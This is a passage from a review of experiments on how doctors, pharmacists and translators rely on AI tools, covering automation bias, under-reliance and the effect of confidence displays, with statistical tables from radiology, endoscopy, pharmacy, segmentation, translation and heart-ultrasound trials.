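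Movement towards the tool is a bias if the person gives its output more weight than its accuracy justifies, or if the weight stays high when the person has good reason to doubt the output. The pathologists seemed to discriminate, giving the AI's value a weight of 0.74 when it was better than their first estimate and 0.30 when it was worse. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the AI is more likely to look better when the first estimate was unusually bad, and a second attempt would probably have improved on that estimate anyway. To measure anchoring cleanly, an experimenter could randomly assign people to see different tool values for the same patch. Any difference between their final answers would then be due to the values they saw.

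Averaging the pathologist's estimate with the tool's, even when sensible, will sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the true value is 30%, the pathologist says 32% and the tool gives 14%, the average is 23%, which is on the wrong side of the sequencing threshold. The pathologist needs some way to tell that the 14% is wrong, such as checking which cells the software missed.

### Wrong categories and false alarms

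In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers controlled. The suggestions were correct for all ten training cases but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

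| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The 11 members of the inexperienced group had read mammograms for five months on average, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

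The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% without suggestions, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a basis for hypotheses rather than proof.

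The middle column also suggests under-reliance, because radiologists gave a different category about one time in five when the suggestion was right. Over all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time and the very experienced group about 71%, while accepting every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time.

In a newer experiment, ten readers examined 60 mammography cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). The readers came from Britain's national breast-screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*. They showed the kind of automation bias in which people miss what the tool fails to flag. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity,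 the share of cancers that a reader detects, fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked at these images slightly less with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

Unexpectedly, readers correctly cleared more of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked when they had its help (39%) than when they read alone (21%). They may have found the marks easy to dismiss, or been reassured by the low scores on some of them. They may also have become less willing to recall women in the second round, which would have raised the share cleared and lowered sensitivity. The AI's missing marks may therefore not fully explain the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%.

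False alarms influenced less experienced readers in a study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine readers examine 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial detection program and once without it. The program gave a false alarm on ten of the scans. The readers first saw five examples in which the program was right, and they were told to look at its marks before the original images.

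Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology. They rated the places where the program gave false alarms as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the program and in 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 9 of these findings without the program and 21 with it. The three board-certified radiologists without a neuroradiology certificate changed less, from 18 to 14 readings rated certainly normal, and the three certified neuroradiologists stayed at 19. With three people in each group, the effect of experience is hard to separate from differences between individuals.

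The same trainees benefited most when the program was right. They found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the program. Someone who misses almost a third of aneurysms has good reason to become more suspicious when a usually reliable program marks something. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Average reading time across all nine readers fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

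Half of the scans in the experiment contained a false alarm, but the ratio of false to true alarms would be different in practice because aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that there would be about eight false alarms for every true one, assuming that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and using published accuracy figures for such programs. Trainees who followed most alarms would order many unnecessary scans.

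Some of this reliance may have little to do with whether radiologists believe the output. Two radiologists told the researchers that they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. One reader added that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. A confidence figure might help the radiologist justify the disagreement, but it would not remove the legal risk.

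### Radiologists who gave the tool too little weight

The largest of these experiments found that radiologists relied too little on a good tool. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and give the probability that each abnormality was present. In some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's probability, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five specialists in chest radiology provided the reference value.

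The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its output, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' answers for the same patient with and without the AI. They modelled the assisted answer in terms of log-odds, where the odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

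log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without AI

A person who combines the evidence correctly has b = d = 1. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. At b = 0.26, an AI result that should quadruple the odds of disease raises them by only 43%.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough should still become more accurate. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's score as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

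Ignoring this overlap can lead someone to adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality and the AI gives a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that score is a reason to suspect the abnormality. But a radiologist who sees a clear shadow and already thinks the probability is 60% should perhaps lower that estimate, because the AI would normally score such a shadow higher. A radiologist who treats the 30% as new evidence will become more certain.

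Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by comparing the AI's evidence alone with what it added to the radiologist's own reading. The error, meaning the gap between the stated probability and a reference value of either 0% or 100%, averaged 22 percentage points.

| The AI's evidence taken alone | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
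| Right direction, too strong | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, because a large benefit in a quarter of assessments offsets smaller harms in the rest. Performance improved when the AI's predicted probability of an abnormality was very low, but got worse when the probability was in the middle of the scale. The researchers calculated that most cases would be better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

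The values of b and d depend on a model of what a perfect reader would have concluded, which the researchers had to estimate from the data. The lack of an average improvement doesn't depend on that model, and it held under several other definitions of the reference value. The 0.26 is not comparable with the pathologists' 0.44, because the 0.26 is a weight on evidence in log-odds and the 0.44 is a weight on a number in percentage points.

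### Both errors in the same people

A trial on Barrett's oesophagus gives the counts needed to compare over-reliance with under-reliance. In Barrett's, the lining of the gullet changes and may develop early cancer, which doctors look for with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,034 pairs of decisions by 22 endoscopists, who judged videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas.

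| Without AI | AI | Pairs | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 | 154 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 | 79 |

When the AI was wrong and the endoscopist had been right, the endoscopist switched to the wrong answer in 20 of 70 cases (29%). When the AI was right and the endoscopist had been wrong, the endoscopist kept a wrong answer in 154 of 240 cases (64%). Under-reliance on the AI was therefore more common than over-reliance, both in total and as a share of the cases where each error was possible.

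The paper's summary gives different percentages because it uses different denominators. It reports that endoscopists disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of cases, which is 165 of all 1,034 pairs. It also reports that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but that figure is 11 of the 122 decisions that changed. Of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, 31 (4.4%) became incorrect.

Ordinary inconsistency explains few of the changes. When the AI agreed with the endoscopist's unaided answer, the endoscopist changed it in only 16 of 724 pairs, about 2%.

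Endoscopists who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 36% of the time when it was right and 29% of the time when it was wrong. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so they showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. Anyone who follows a tool in about a third of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, will accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

In this trial, the endoscopists would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more often. The AI was right in 240 of the 310 disagreements (77%). The endoscopists were right in 69% of cases without it and 74% with it, but would have reached 85% by always accepting its answer. A general warning about automation bias could have made them less accurate. In a department with a weaker tool or more skilled users, the same amount of reliance can be too much.

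A better solution is to follow the tool selectively, and the steadiness of the highlighted area may help users decide when to follow it. The area stayed on the screen steadily in 82% of the changes that corrected an error, but in only 38% of those that introduced one. Some endoscopists could not say why they had rejected correct output, except that it "did not feel right".

Expertise did not clearly protect against wrong AI output. The four experts gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 5 of 18 cases, about the same rate as the other endoscopists (15 of 52). The experts corrected their own errors with the AI's help less often, in 16 of 57 cases compared with 70 of 183 for the others. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people who are reluctant to accept correct advice can still be swayed by wrong advice.

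Reliance also varies with a person's own certainty. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI output helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. The source of the advice may also matter. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI than from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. However, they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

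### Learning from outcomes that contradict the tool

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn when to distrust a tool if they see evidence of its mistakes immediately. In two online experiments, 105 and 118 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

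The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | Label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
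|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Both ratings for the high-sensitivity group are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have rated how often the drug seemed to work, without comparing treated patients with untreated ones. This could explain much of the overestimate for the useless drug, but not the effect of the labels, since treated patients with the low-sensitivity label recovered just as often.

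Following the labels also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 high-sensitivity patients untreated on average, too few to show how often such patients recover without the drug. A cardiologist who accepts nearly every automated measurement has a similar problem, because errors go unnoticed when nobody repeats the measurement.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories or information about how well the AI had been tested. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These physicians had only the label and the outcome, whereas a pathologist or radiologist can inspect the image. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of its reliability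 did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug.

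## Experiments that added confidence to professionals' tools

Few experiments have tested whether professionals catch more of a tool's mistakes when they can see its confidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, only two of which examined the effect of showing the AI's certainty. In one of the two, showing certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI appeared highly certain.

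### Checking pills

The most detailed trial comes from pharmacy. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 US pharmacists compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accept or reject each bottle. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI advice and 100 without. The researchers randomised which set came first.

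The software was a neural network that identified the pill in the photograph. Half of the pharmacists saw only ticks or crosses showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other half also saw a histogram. The software used dropout to analyse each photograph 50 times in slightly different ways, and the histogram plotted the 50 resulting probabilities of a match. A tall green peak meant high confidence, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant low confidence.

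In the AI set, 24 of the 100 bottles held the wrong pill. The software normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose photographs on which it was right only 79% of the time, so that pharmacists would see enough of its errors. Its advice was right on 82 bottles because it also recommended rejecting three wrong pills that it had misidentified.

| Pill in the bottle | AI's advice | Bottles per pharmacist | Correct with plain advice | Correct with histogram | Correct without AI |
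|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Right | Reject | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
| Wrong | Reject | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Wrong | Accept | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| All bottles | | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% | 91.3% |

The figures without AI, one for all the right pills and one for all the wrong ones, come from a different set of photographs. Overall accuracy was highest with plain advice, but its 1.1-point lead over the histogram could easily be due to chance.

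Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong pill. But each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, so the 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 of 30 decisions, all about the same two photographs. A difference of two decisions is very weak evidence that the histogram protected them.

The other rows are more informative about how the histogram changed decisions. The histogram group let through about 18 of all the wrong pills, compared with about 34 for the plain-advice group, but it needlessly rejected about 86 of all the right pills, compared with about 52. With these numbers, the histogram is the better choice if missing a wrong pill is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a right one, which it surely is.

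Wrong pills are much rarer in a real pharmacy than in the trial, which changes the trade-off. Suppose 150 of 10,000 bottles hold the wrong pill and the software's advice is always right. At the trial's rates, pharmacists with the histogram would catch about six more wrong pills than those with plain advice, but would also reject about 500 more right ones. The histogram would then be worthwhile only if missing a wrong pill were about 80 times as bad as rejecting a right one. It may be, since a needless rejection usually leads to a second look, while a wrong drug can put someone in hospital. The rates would probably also change if wrong pills were this rare.

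Extra caution explains only part of the pattern. In Lester and colleagues' figures, when the software wrongly advised rejecting a correct pill, pharmacists with the histogram accepted it more often than those with plain advice. This contradicts the paper's statement that the histogram group was more likely to reject a bottle whatever the AI advised. When the advice was to reject, the histogram group did better on both correct and incorrect pills, which would fit with their taking a flat histogram as a reason to doubt the advice. When the advice was to accept, they were more suspicious of every bottle.

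However, these comparisons are between different people. The histogram group was younger (36 on average, compared with 43), and only one of its 15 members had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. The published accuracy without AI pools both groups, so it can't show whether the histogram group was already more cautious.

Adding errors to the test also makes even a perfectly calibrated confidence display overconfident. Suppose that in normal use the software is right on nine out of ten pills that it identifies with 90% confidence. By choosing photographs it had misidentified, the researchers raised the ratio of wrong to right identifications about 17-fold. If the ratio rose equally at every level of confidence, the software would make 17 wrong identifications for every nine right ones at the 90% level, so it would be right only about 35% of the time. The same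 problem affects any experiment that adds a tool's errors without recalibrating its confidence.

The histogram group also decided faster. When the software correctly advised rejecting a pill, they took 5.4 seconds and the plain-advice group took 6.3. When it wrongly advised rejecting one, the times were 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. Plain advice never saved time compared with working alone, but the histogram did, except when the software wrongly advised rejecting a pill.

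### Where the pharmacists looked

The faster decisions are surprising because an extra chart takes time to read. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed webcam recordings of eye movements from the same trial. The table shows where pharmacists last looked before deciding.

| Last place looked at | Without AI | Plain advice | Histogram |
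|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the bottle | 66.4% | 47.7% | 24.4% |
| Reference image | 33.6% | 20.2% | 10.5% |
| Ticks and crosses | – | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Histogram | – | – | 50.6% |

When the histogram was shown, only about a third of checks ended with the pharmacist looking at a picture of a pill. Pharmacists may have used the histogram as a final confirmation, which could save time but also makes the software's output the last thing they consider. Reading order may explain some of the effect, because the AI's advice was at the bottom right of the screen.

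These pharmacists still looked at the photograph, typically for 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds both with plain advice and without AI. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the histogram made them doubt the advice and go back to check. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their shorter decision times. The webcam data can't confirm it or rule it out, because typical viewing times for all the areas add up to about two seconds, less than half the time a decision took.

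Pharmacists also looked at the photograph for longer when the advice was wrong (1.30 seconds, compared with 0.81 when it was right). They may have noticed that something was wrong, or the pills that the software misidentifies may also be hard for people to identify.

In separate papers on the same experiment, Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram because it helped pharmacists catch more wrong pills, while Tsai and colleagues prefer the plain display because the histogram may overload pharmacists. With 15 people per group, the experiment doesn't strongly support either preference.

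### Coloured maps over an outline

Software that outlines organs on a scan can also show a map of the uncertainty in each part of the scan. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested such a map with four radiation oncologists at Skåne University Hospital in Sweden, who had seven to 18 years' experience of outlining. Each oncologist corrected the software's outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again, this time with the map, which ran from blue (low uncertainty) to red (high).

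The map came from ten similar networks, each trained on nine tenths of the same 434 patients. Its colours showed how much the networks' scores differed at each voxel, not a calibrated chance of error.

Three oncologists were faster with the uncertainty map, saving 0.7, 1 and 2 minutes per patient (15%, 14% and 33%). The fourth only estimated the time, giving seven minutes both with and without the map. With the map, the oncologists edited half as many voxels in the areas of the prostate with the lowest uncertainty.

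The oncologists always received the map in the second round, so its effect cannot be separated from that of practice. By then each oncologist had corrected 35 pairs of outlines from this software and knew what to expect from it. Four weeks may be long enough to forget a patient, but not to lose that skill. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem and that they did not measure how much an oncologist's outlines vary from one attempt to the next. If half of the patients had come with the map in the first round and the other half in the second, practice would have affected both conditions about equally.

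For the rectum, the oncologists also had a map and were making corrections for the second time, but the number of edits showed no clear trend. Neither practice nor the map can therefore have reduced edits everywhere.

Even if the map did cause the change, fewer edits are an improvement only where the map is right. An edit in a blue area might be a needless adjustment of a millimetre, and skipping it would save time without making the outline worse. But it might also correct a mistake shared by all ten networks, since they had learned from largely the same patients at one hospital. Rogowski and colleagues compared the edited outlines with the software's and with each other, but not with an independent reference, so they can't say which edits the oncologists should have kept.

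For one patient's prostate, an oncologist changed the outline substantially without the uncertainty map but barely changed it with the map. For another patient's rectum, the map marked a large uncertain region, and a different oncologist included tissue there that they had left out the first time. In both cases, the map may have made the outline better or worse.

The researchers had expected the oncologists to concentrate on the areas of high uncertainty, but the largest change was in the areas of low uncertainty, so the map seems to have worked mainly as reassurance. One stated drawback was that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region. Reassurance did little harm on average here because the software's outlines and the edited ones overlapped almost perfectly, with typical Dice coefficients of 0.97 to 0.99, but it would be riskier with a weaker tool.

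The oncologists' opinions of the map did not reliably reflect its effect on them. Three of the four found it helpful. The fourth did not, but was still 14% faster with it and became less confident in both outlines.

### Why higher trust is not a success

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for comparing review times. Nine physicians each reviewed outlines of infected areas in 30 spinal scans, 15 with an uncertainty map and 15 without. The researchers chose ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones, and randomly assigned the scans to the two conditions.

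| Measure | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 45.2 s | 38.6 s |
| Trust in the outline (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The 15% time saving is more convincing than the prostate result because practice is less likely to explain it. But the physicians rated the outlines without correcting them, so nobody knows whether they found the errors.

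Duan and colleagues present the rise in trust as a benefit, which is doubtful because a third of the outlines were poor by design. A useful map should raise trust in good outlines and lower it in poor ones. If trust in the ten good outlines rose from 3.2 to 4.2 and trust in the ten poor ones fell from 3.2 to 2.2, the average would not change, and the map would look less successful than one that reassured physicians about every outline. The published results don't separate trust scores by outline quality, so they can't show whether the map helped physicians tell good outlines from poor ones or just reassured them about both.

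The quality ratings suggest that the maps somewhat reassured physicians whether or not an outline was good. Physicians rated the outlines 0.3 points higher when they saw a map, even though the map didn't improve the outlines. Trust rose most among residents, by 0.9 points, and least among the most senior physicians, by 0.4. Residents are probably also the least able to spot a bad outline unaided, but with three people at each level, the difference in trust is only suggestive.

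Scans with higher uncertainty on the map had more errors. In the third of test scans with the lowest uncertainty, 2.1% of pixels were wrong, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest. However, the map's values were not error rates. Scans in the highest third averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a physician who read that as a 79% chance of error would be far too pessimistic. Duan and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.092, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 0.79 and 18.4% unless the two calculations used different scales. At the cut-off they propose, about one in ten of the scans marked as low-risk had an unreliable outline.

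For these reasons, Jackson and colleagues recommend that research aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept advice only when it deserves acceptance. Studies can assess this better by observing what people do. *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (van der Zander, Roumans and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a calibrated confidence score improved endoscopists' trust in software that classifies growths in the bowel. The endoscopists diagnosed each of 60 polyps themselves before seeing the software's answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6% once endoscopists saw the software's predictions. How often they used a prediction depended on how the software presented its confidence and on whether consulting it was required or optional.

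The 7.3-point gain came from seeing a prediction and taking a second look, not from the confidence score. The finding about presentation shows that the way a prediction is displayed can change how much people rely on it, even when the prediction stays the same.

### Highlighted errors in translations

Professional translators do a similar task when they correct a machine's draft. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measured their speed, their edits and the errors that remained. The researchers recruited 42 professionals who translate from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them corrected medical abstracts and social media posts, while the others prepared corrections beforehand or judged the results.

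Six of the 24 saw plain text. The other 18 saw likely errors highlighted, with six people for each of three methods. One method used the translation model's own uncertainty, again measured with dropout. Another used a separate program trained on errors that people had marked. The third highlighted words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, which is roughly the best that software could do.

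No method made translators consistently faster. When Sarti and colleagues compared the same people with and without highlights, two thirds were slower with highlights on medical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The researchers suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

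With highlights, translators into Italian also edited more of the text (12–16%, compared with 5% without), while translators into Dutch edited less (9–11%, compared with 14%). Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. Only three people worked with each language and method, so the habits of a few individuals are at least as likely an explanation.

To test thoroughness, the researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a reversed number or a missing "not". Other professionals then marked the errors that remained in a sample of the finished texts. The last column below shows the sum of the averages for the two languages. The uncorrected drafts had 94 major errors.

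| Highlights from | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 43 |
| Model's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 60 |
| Trained program | 62% | 60% | 58 |
| Earlier translators | 65% | 63% | 38 |

Translators with highlights corrected more of the planted errors, but that did not guarantee a better final text. Those with either kind of automatic highlight left more major errors overall than translators with none. Most of the excess came from the Italian texts, where highlights based on the model's own uncertainty did worst. With three translators in each group, the excess may not be a real effect.

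Translators also did not always correct the errors that were marked. Highlights based on the model's own uncertainty marked every planted error, but translators fixed only 60% of those errors, the same share as with highlights from the trained program, which marked 62%. Highlights covered about a sixth of the text, so real errors were marked alongside many false alarms. Several translators called the highlights distracting. Most said that the highlights had neither influenced their edits nor helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, though the results for the planted errors suggest otherwise.

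People may skip whatever the software leaves unmarked. The trained program failed to highlight three of the planted errors in either language. Its users corrected 36% of these, and translators without highlights corrected 39%, so there is no general sign of this effect. But all six translators without highlights fixed one of the three errors, a piece of added text, while only three of the six who used the trained program did.

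### Speed, accuracy and misplaced reassurance

The evidence that showing confidence saves time is moderately good for medical images. Of the three medical studies that timed people, only the spinal tuberculosis study had the same physicians view scans with and without the display in a balanced order, so its saving of about 15% is the most credible estimate. That estimate applies to looking at an outline, not to correcting one. The translators' results are a reason to doubt that every kind of work would see the same saving, because a warning can also add something to check. A shorter review helps only if the person still finds the errors, which the two studies of outlines did not measure.

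There is no good evidence that professionals' final results are more accurate when a tool adds its confidence to its advice. The pharmacist experiment is the only one that compared the two directly with a known right answer for every case, and its histogram changed the kinds of errors pharmacists made more than the number. This is consistent with most of the laboratory experiments. A department that cares much more about one kind of error might still want such a display, but it should choose it for that reason and measure both kinds.

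Whether confidence displays falsely reassure professionals remains largely untested, because each study included very few cases in which the tool was confident and wrong. The pharmacists saw two bottles that the tool wrongly advised them to accept. The spinal study included five obvious failures, one of which the map did not flag, but the study did not record whether physicians noticed. Suppose a reassuring display lowered the share of confident errors that people catch from 80% to 70%. An experiment would need about 290 decisions on such errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting that drop, even if every decision were independent, and the pharmacist trial had 30.

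## Trials of correcting a ready-made measurement

Most measurement tools give the professional a finished value or outline to correct, with or without a confidence score. Heart-ultrasound departments already divide the work this way between a sonographer, who traces the heart chamber and calculates an ejection fraction, and a cardiologist, who then adjusts the tracing or leaves it alone. Researchers can therefore replace the sonographer's measurement with the software's and see how the cardiologist's final value changes.

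### The blinded ejection-fraction trial

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared initial measurements by AI and by sonographers, using 3,495 heart scans from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The trial randomly assigned 1,740 scans to be measured first by AI and 1,755 by a sonographer. The 25 sonographers had an average of 14 years' experience. Ten cardiologists then set the final values in their usual reporting software, where they saw the whole scan with one set of tracings. They did not know whether AI or a sonographer had made the tracings.

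The researchers showed the cardiologists only one of the heartbeats traced by the software, because tracing every beat, which the software can do but busy sonographers rarely do, could have revealed the source. Afterwards the cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of scans, guessed wrongly for 24% and were unsure about the rest.

The main outcome was how often the cardiologist changed the first value by more than five percentage points.

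| Outcome | AI first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Changed at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Average change | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Moved across the 35% line | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Cardiologist's time (median) | 54 s | 64 s |
| Sonographer's time (median) | 0 s | 119 s |

Doctors use the 35% threshold when they consider an implantable defibrillator. On average, the AI saved sonographers 131 seconds per scan and cardiologists 8 seconds. Over 1,000 scans, that is about 36 hours for sonographers and two for cardiologists. Nearly all of the saving came from skipping the first manual measurement.

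The cardiologists were blinded, so their attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain these differences. However, the main outcome compares the final value with one the cardiologist had just seen. A cardiologist who accepted every value without looking would have produced a perfect score, and software with plausible-looking mistakes could also have done well. The cardiologists did not accept everything. They made substantial changes in both groups at more than three times the rates the researchers had expected when planning the trial, which were 5% for the AI group and 8% for the sonographer group.

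### The pull of the first value

Each scan already had an ejection fraction from 2019, when a cardiologist had read it for the patient's care. The trial's final values differed from this independent reading by an average of 6.29 points when the AI made the initial measurement and 7.23 points when a sonographer did. They differed from the initial measurement shown on screen by only about 3 to 4 points. He et al. interpret this gap as anchoring.

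If the cardiologists had ignored the first value, their own should have differed from it about as much as two independent readings differ. The actual difference was about half that, which suggests a weight of advice of roughly one half. Some of this apparent influence may instead arise because a cardiologist who adjusts an existing tracing measures the same heartbeat from the same angle, whereas the earlier reader may have chosen a different film or beat.

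The pull was not necessarily harmful, since the final values were closer to the earlier reading when the AI made the first measurement. The 0.94-point difference probably understates the improvement, because the earlier readings also contain errors. The published averages and standard deviations give a root-mean-square gap of 8.7 points in the AI group and 9.5 in the sonographer group. If the earlier readings were as noisy as the sonographer group's final values and all the errors were independent, the typical error in a final value would be 6.7 points after a sonographer's measurement and 5.4 after the AI's.

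The software was trained on 144,184 videos from Stanford and none from Cedars-Sinai, so it cannot have gained this advantage by copying the local cardiologists' habits. But the earlier reading was one person's interpretation of an ultrasound scan, so comparing against it would not reveal a bias common to all such readings. Even with the AI, half of the final values differed from the earlier reading by more than five points.

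### Poor images

The AI's advantage disappeared on the 648 scans with poor images. On those scans, cardiologists changed the AI's values by 4.22 points on average and the sonographers' by 4.27. On adequate images the figures were 2.45 and 3.53, and on good ones 2.01 and 3.51. The difference on poor images is uncertain by about a point in either direction, so the AI could still be modestly better or worse than the sonographers there.

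The researchers excluded the worst images, 274 scans (7% of those they screened) in which the sonographer could not trace the chamber. If a department's software produces values for such scans, the trial does not show whether a cardiologist can correct them.

In another subgroup comparison, cardiologists changed the AI's values by only 1.85 points when they were unsure who had made the tracing, and by 3.64 points when they guessed that the source was AI. For the sonographers' values, the changes were 3.56 and 3.82 points. Suspicion of AI may not have caused the extra editing, because the cardiologists guessed after finishing each scan, and having made a large correction may have prompted the guess.

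### Later heart-ultrasound trials

Heo, Lee and Chang (2026) review later studies in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*. The closest successor is a randomised crossover trial in Japan, in which four sonographers carried out 585 screening examinations with and without automated measurement. With AI, the average examination took 13.0 minutes instead of 14.3, and the number of measurements per examination rose 3.4-fold. The sonographers also reported less fatigue.

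The sonographers completed 16.7 examinations a day with AI and 14.1 without. Shorter examinations cannot fully explain this, because total examination time rose from about 202 to 217 minutes a day. The sonographers must have spent less of the day on other things, perhaps work between patients. They also knew when they had the AI, which may have affected their pace.

The extra measurements give the cardiologist more to check, and if review time per examination stays the same, each number gets less than a third of the attention it had before. Heo and colleagues warn that a cardiologist who receives a pre-filled report may gradually come to accept it instead of interpreting the scan, particularly in a busy department. In the Japanese trial, the measurements had 90% clinical agreement with expert-endorsed values, which would be less reassuring if the experts had seen the software's values first.

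Commercial programs also differ from one another. On scans from 116 people, they gave significantly different results for six of ten measurements, although they varied no more than human readers did. A patient's heart could therefore seem to change between visits only because the hospital had changed its software. Heo and colleagues note that most of the workflow studies are small and single-centre.

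### Bone age against a separate panel

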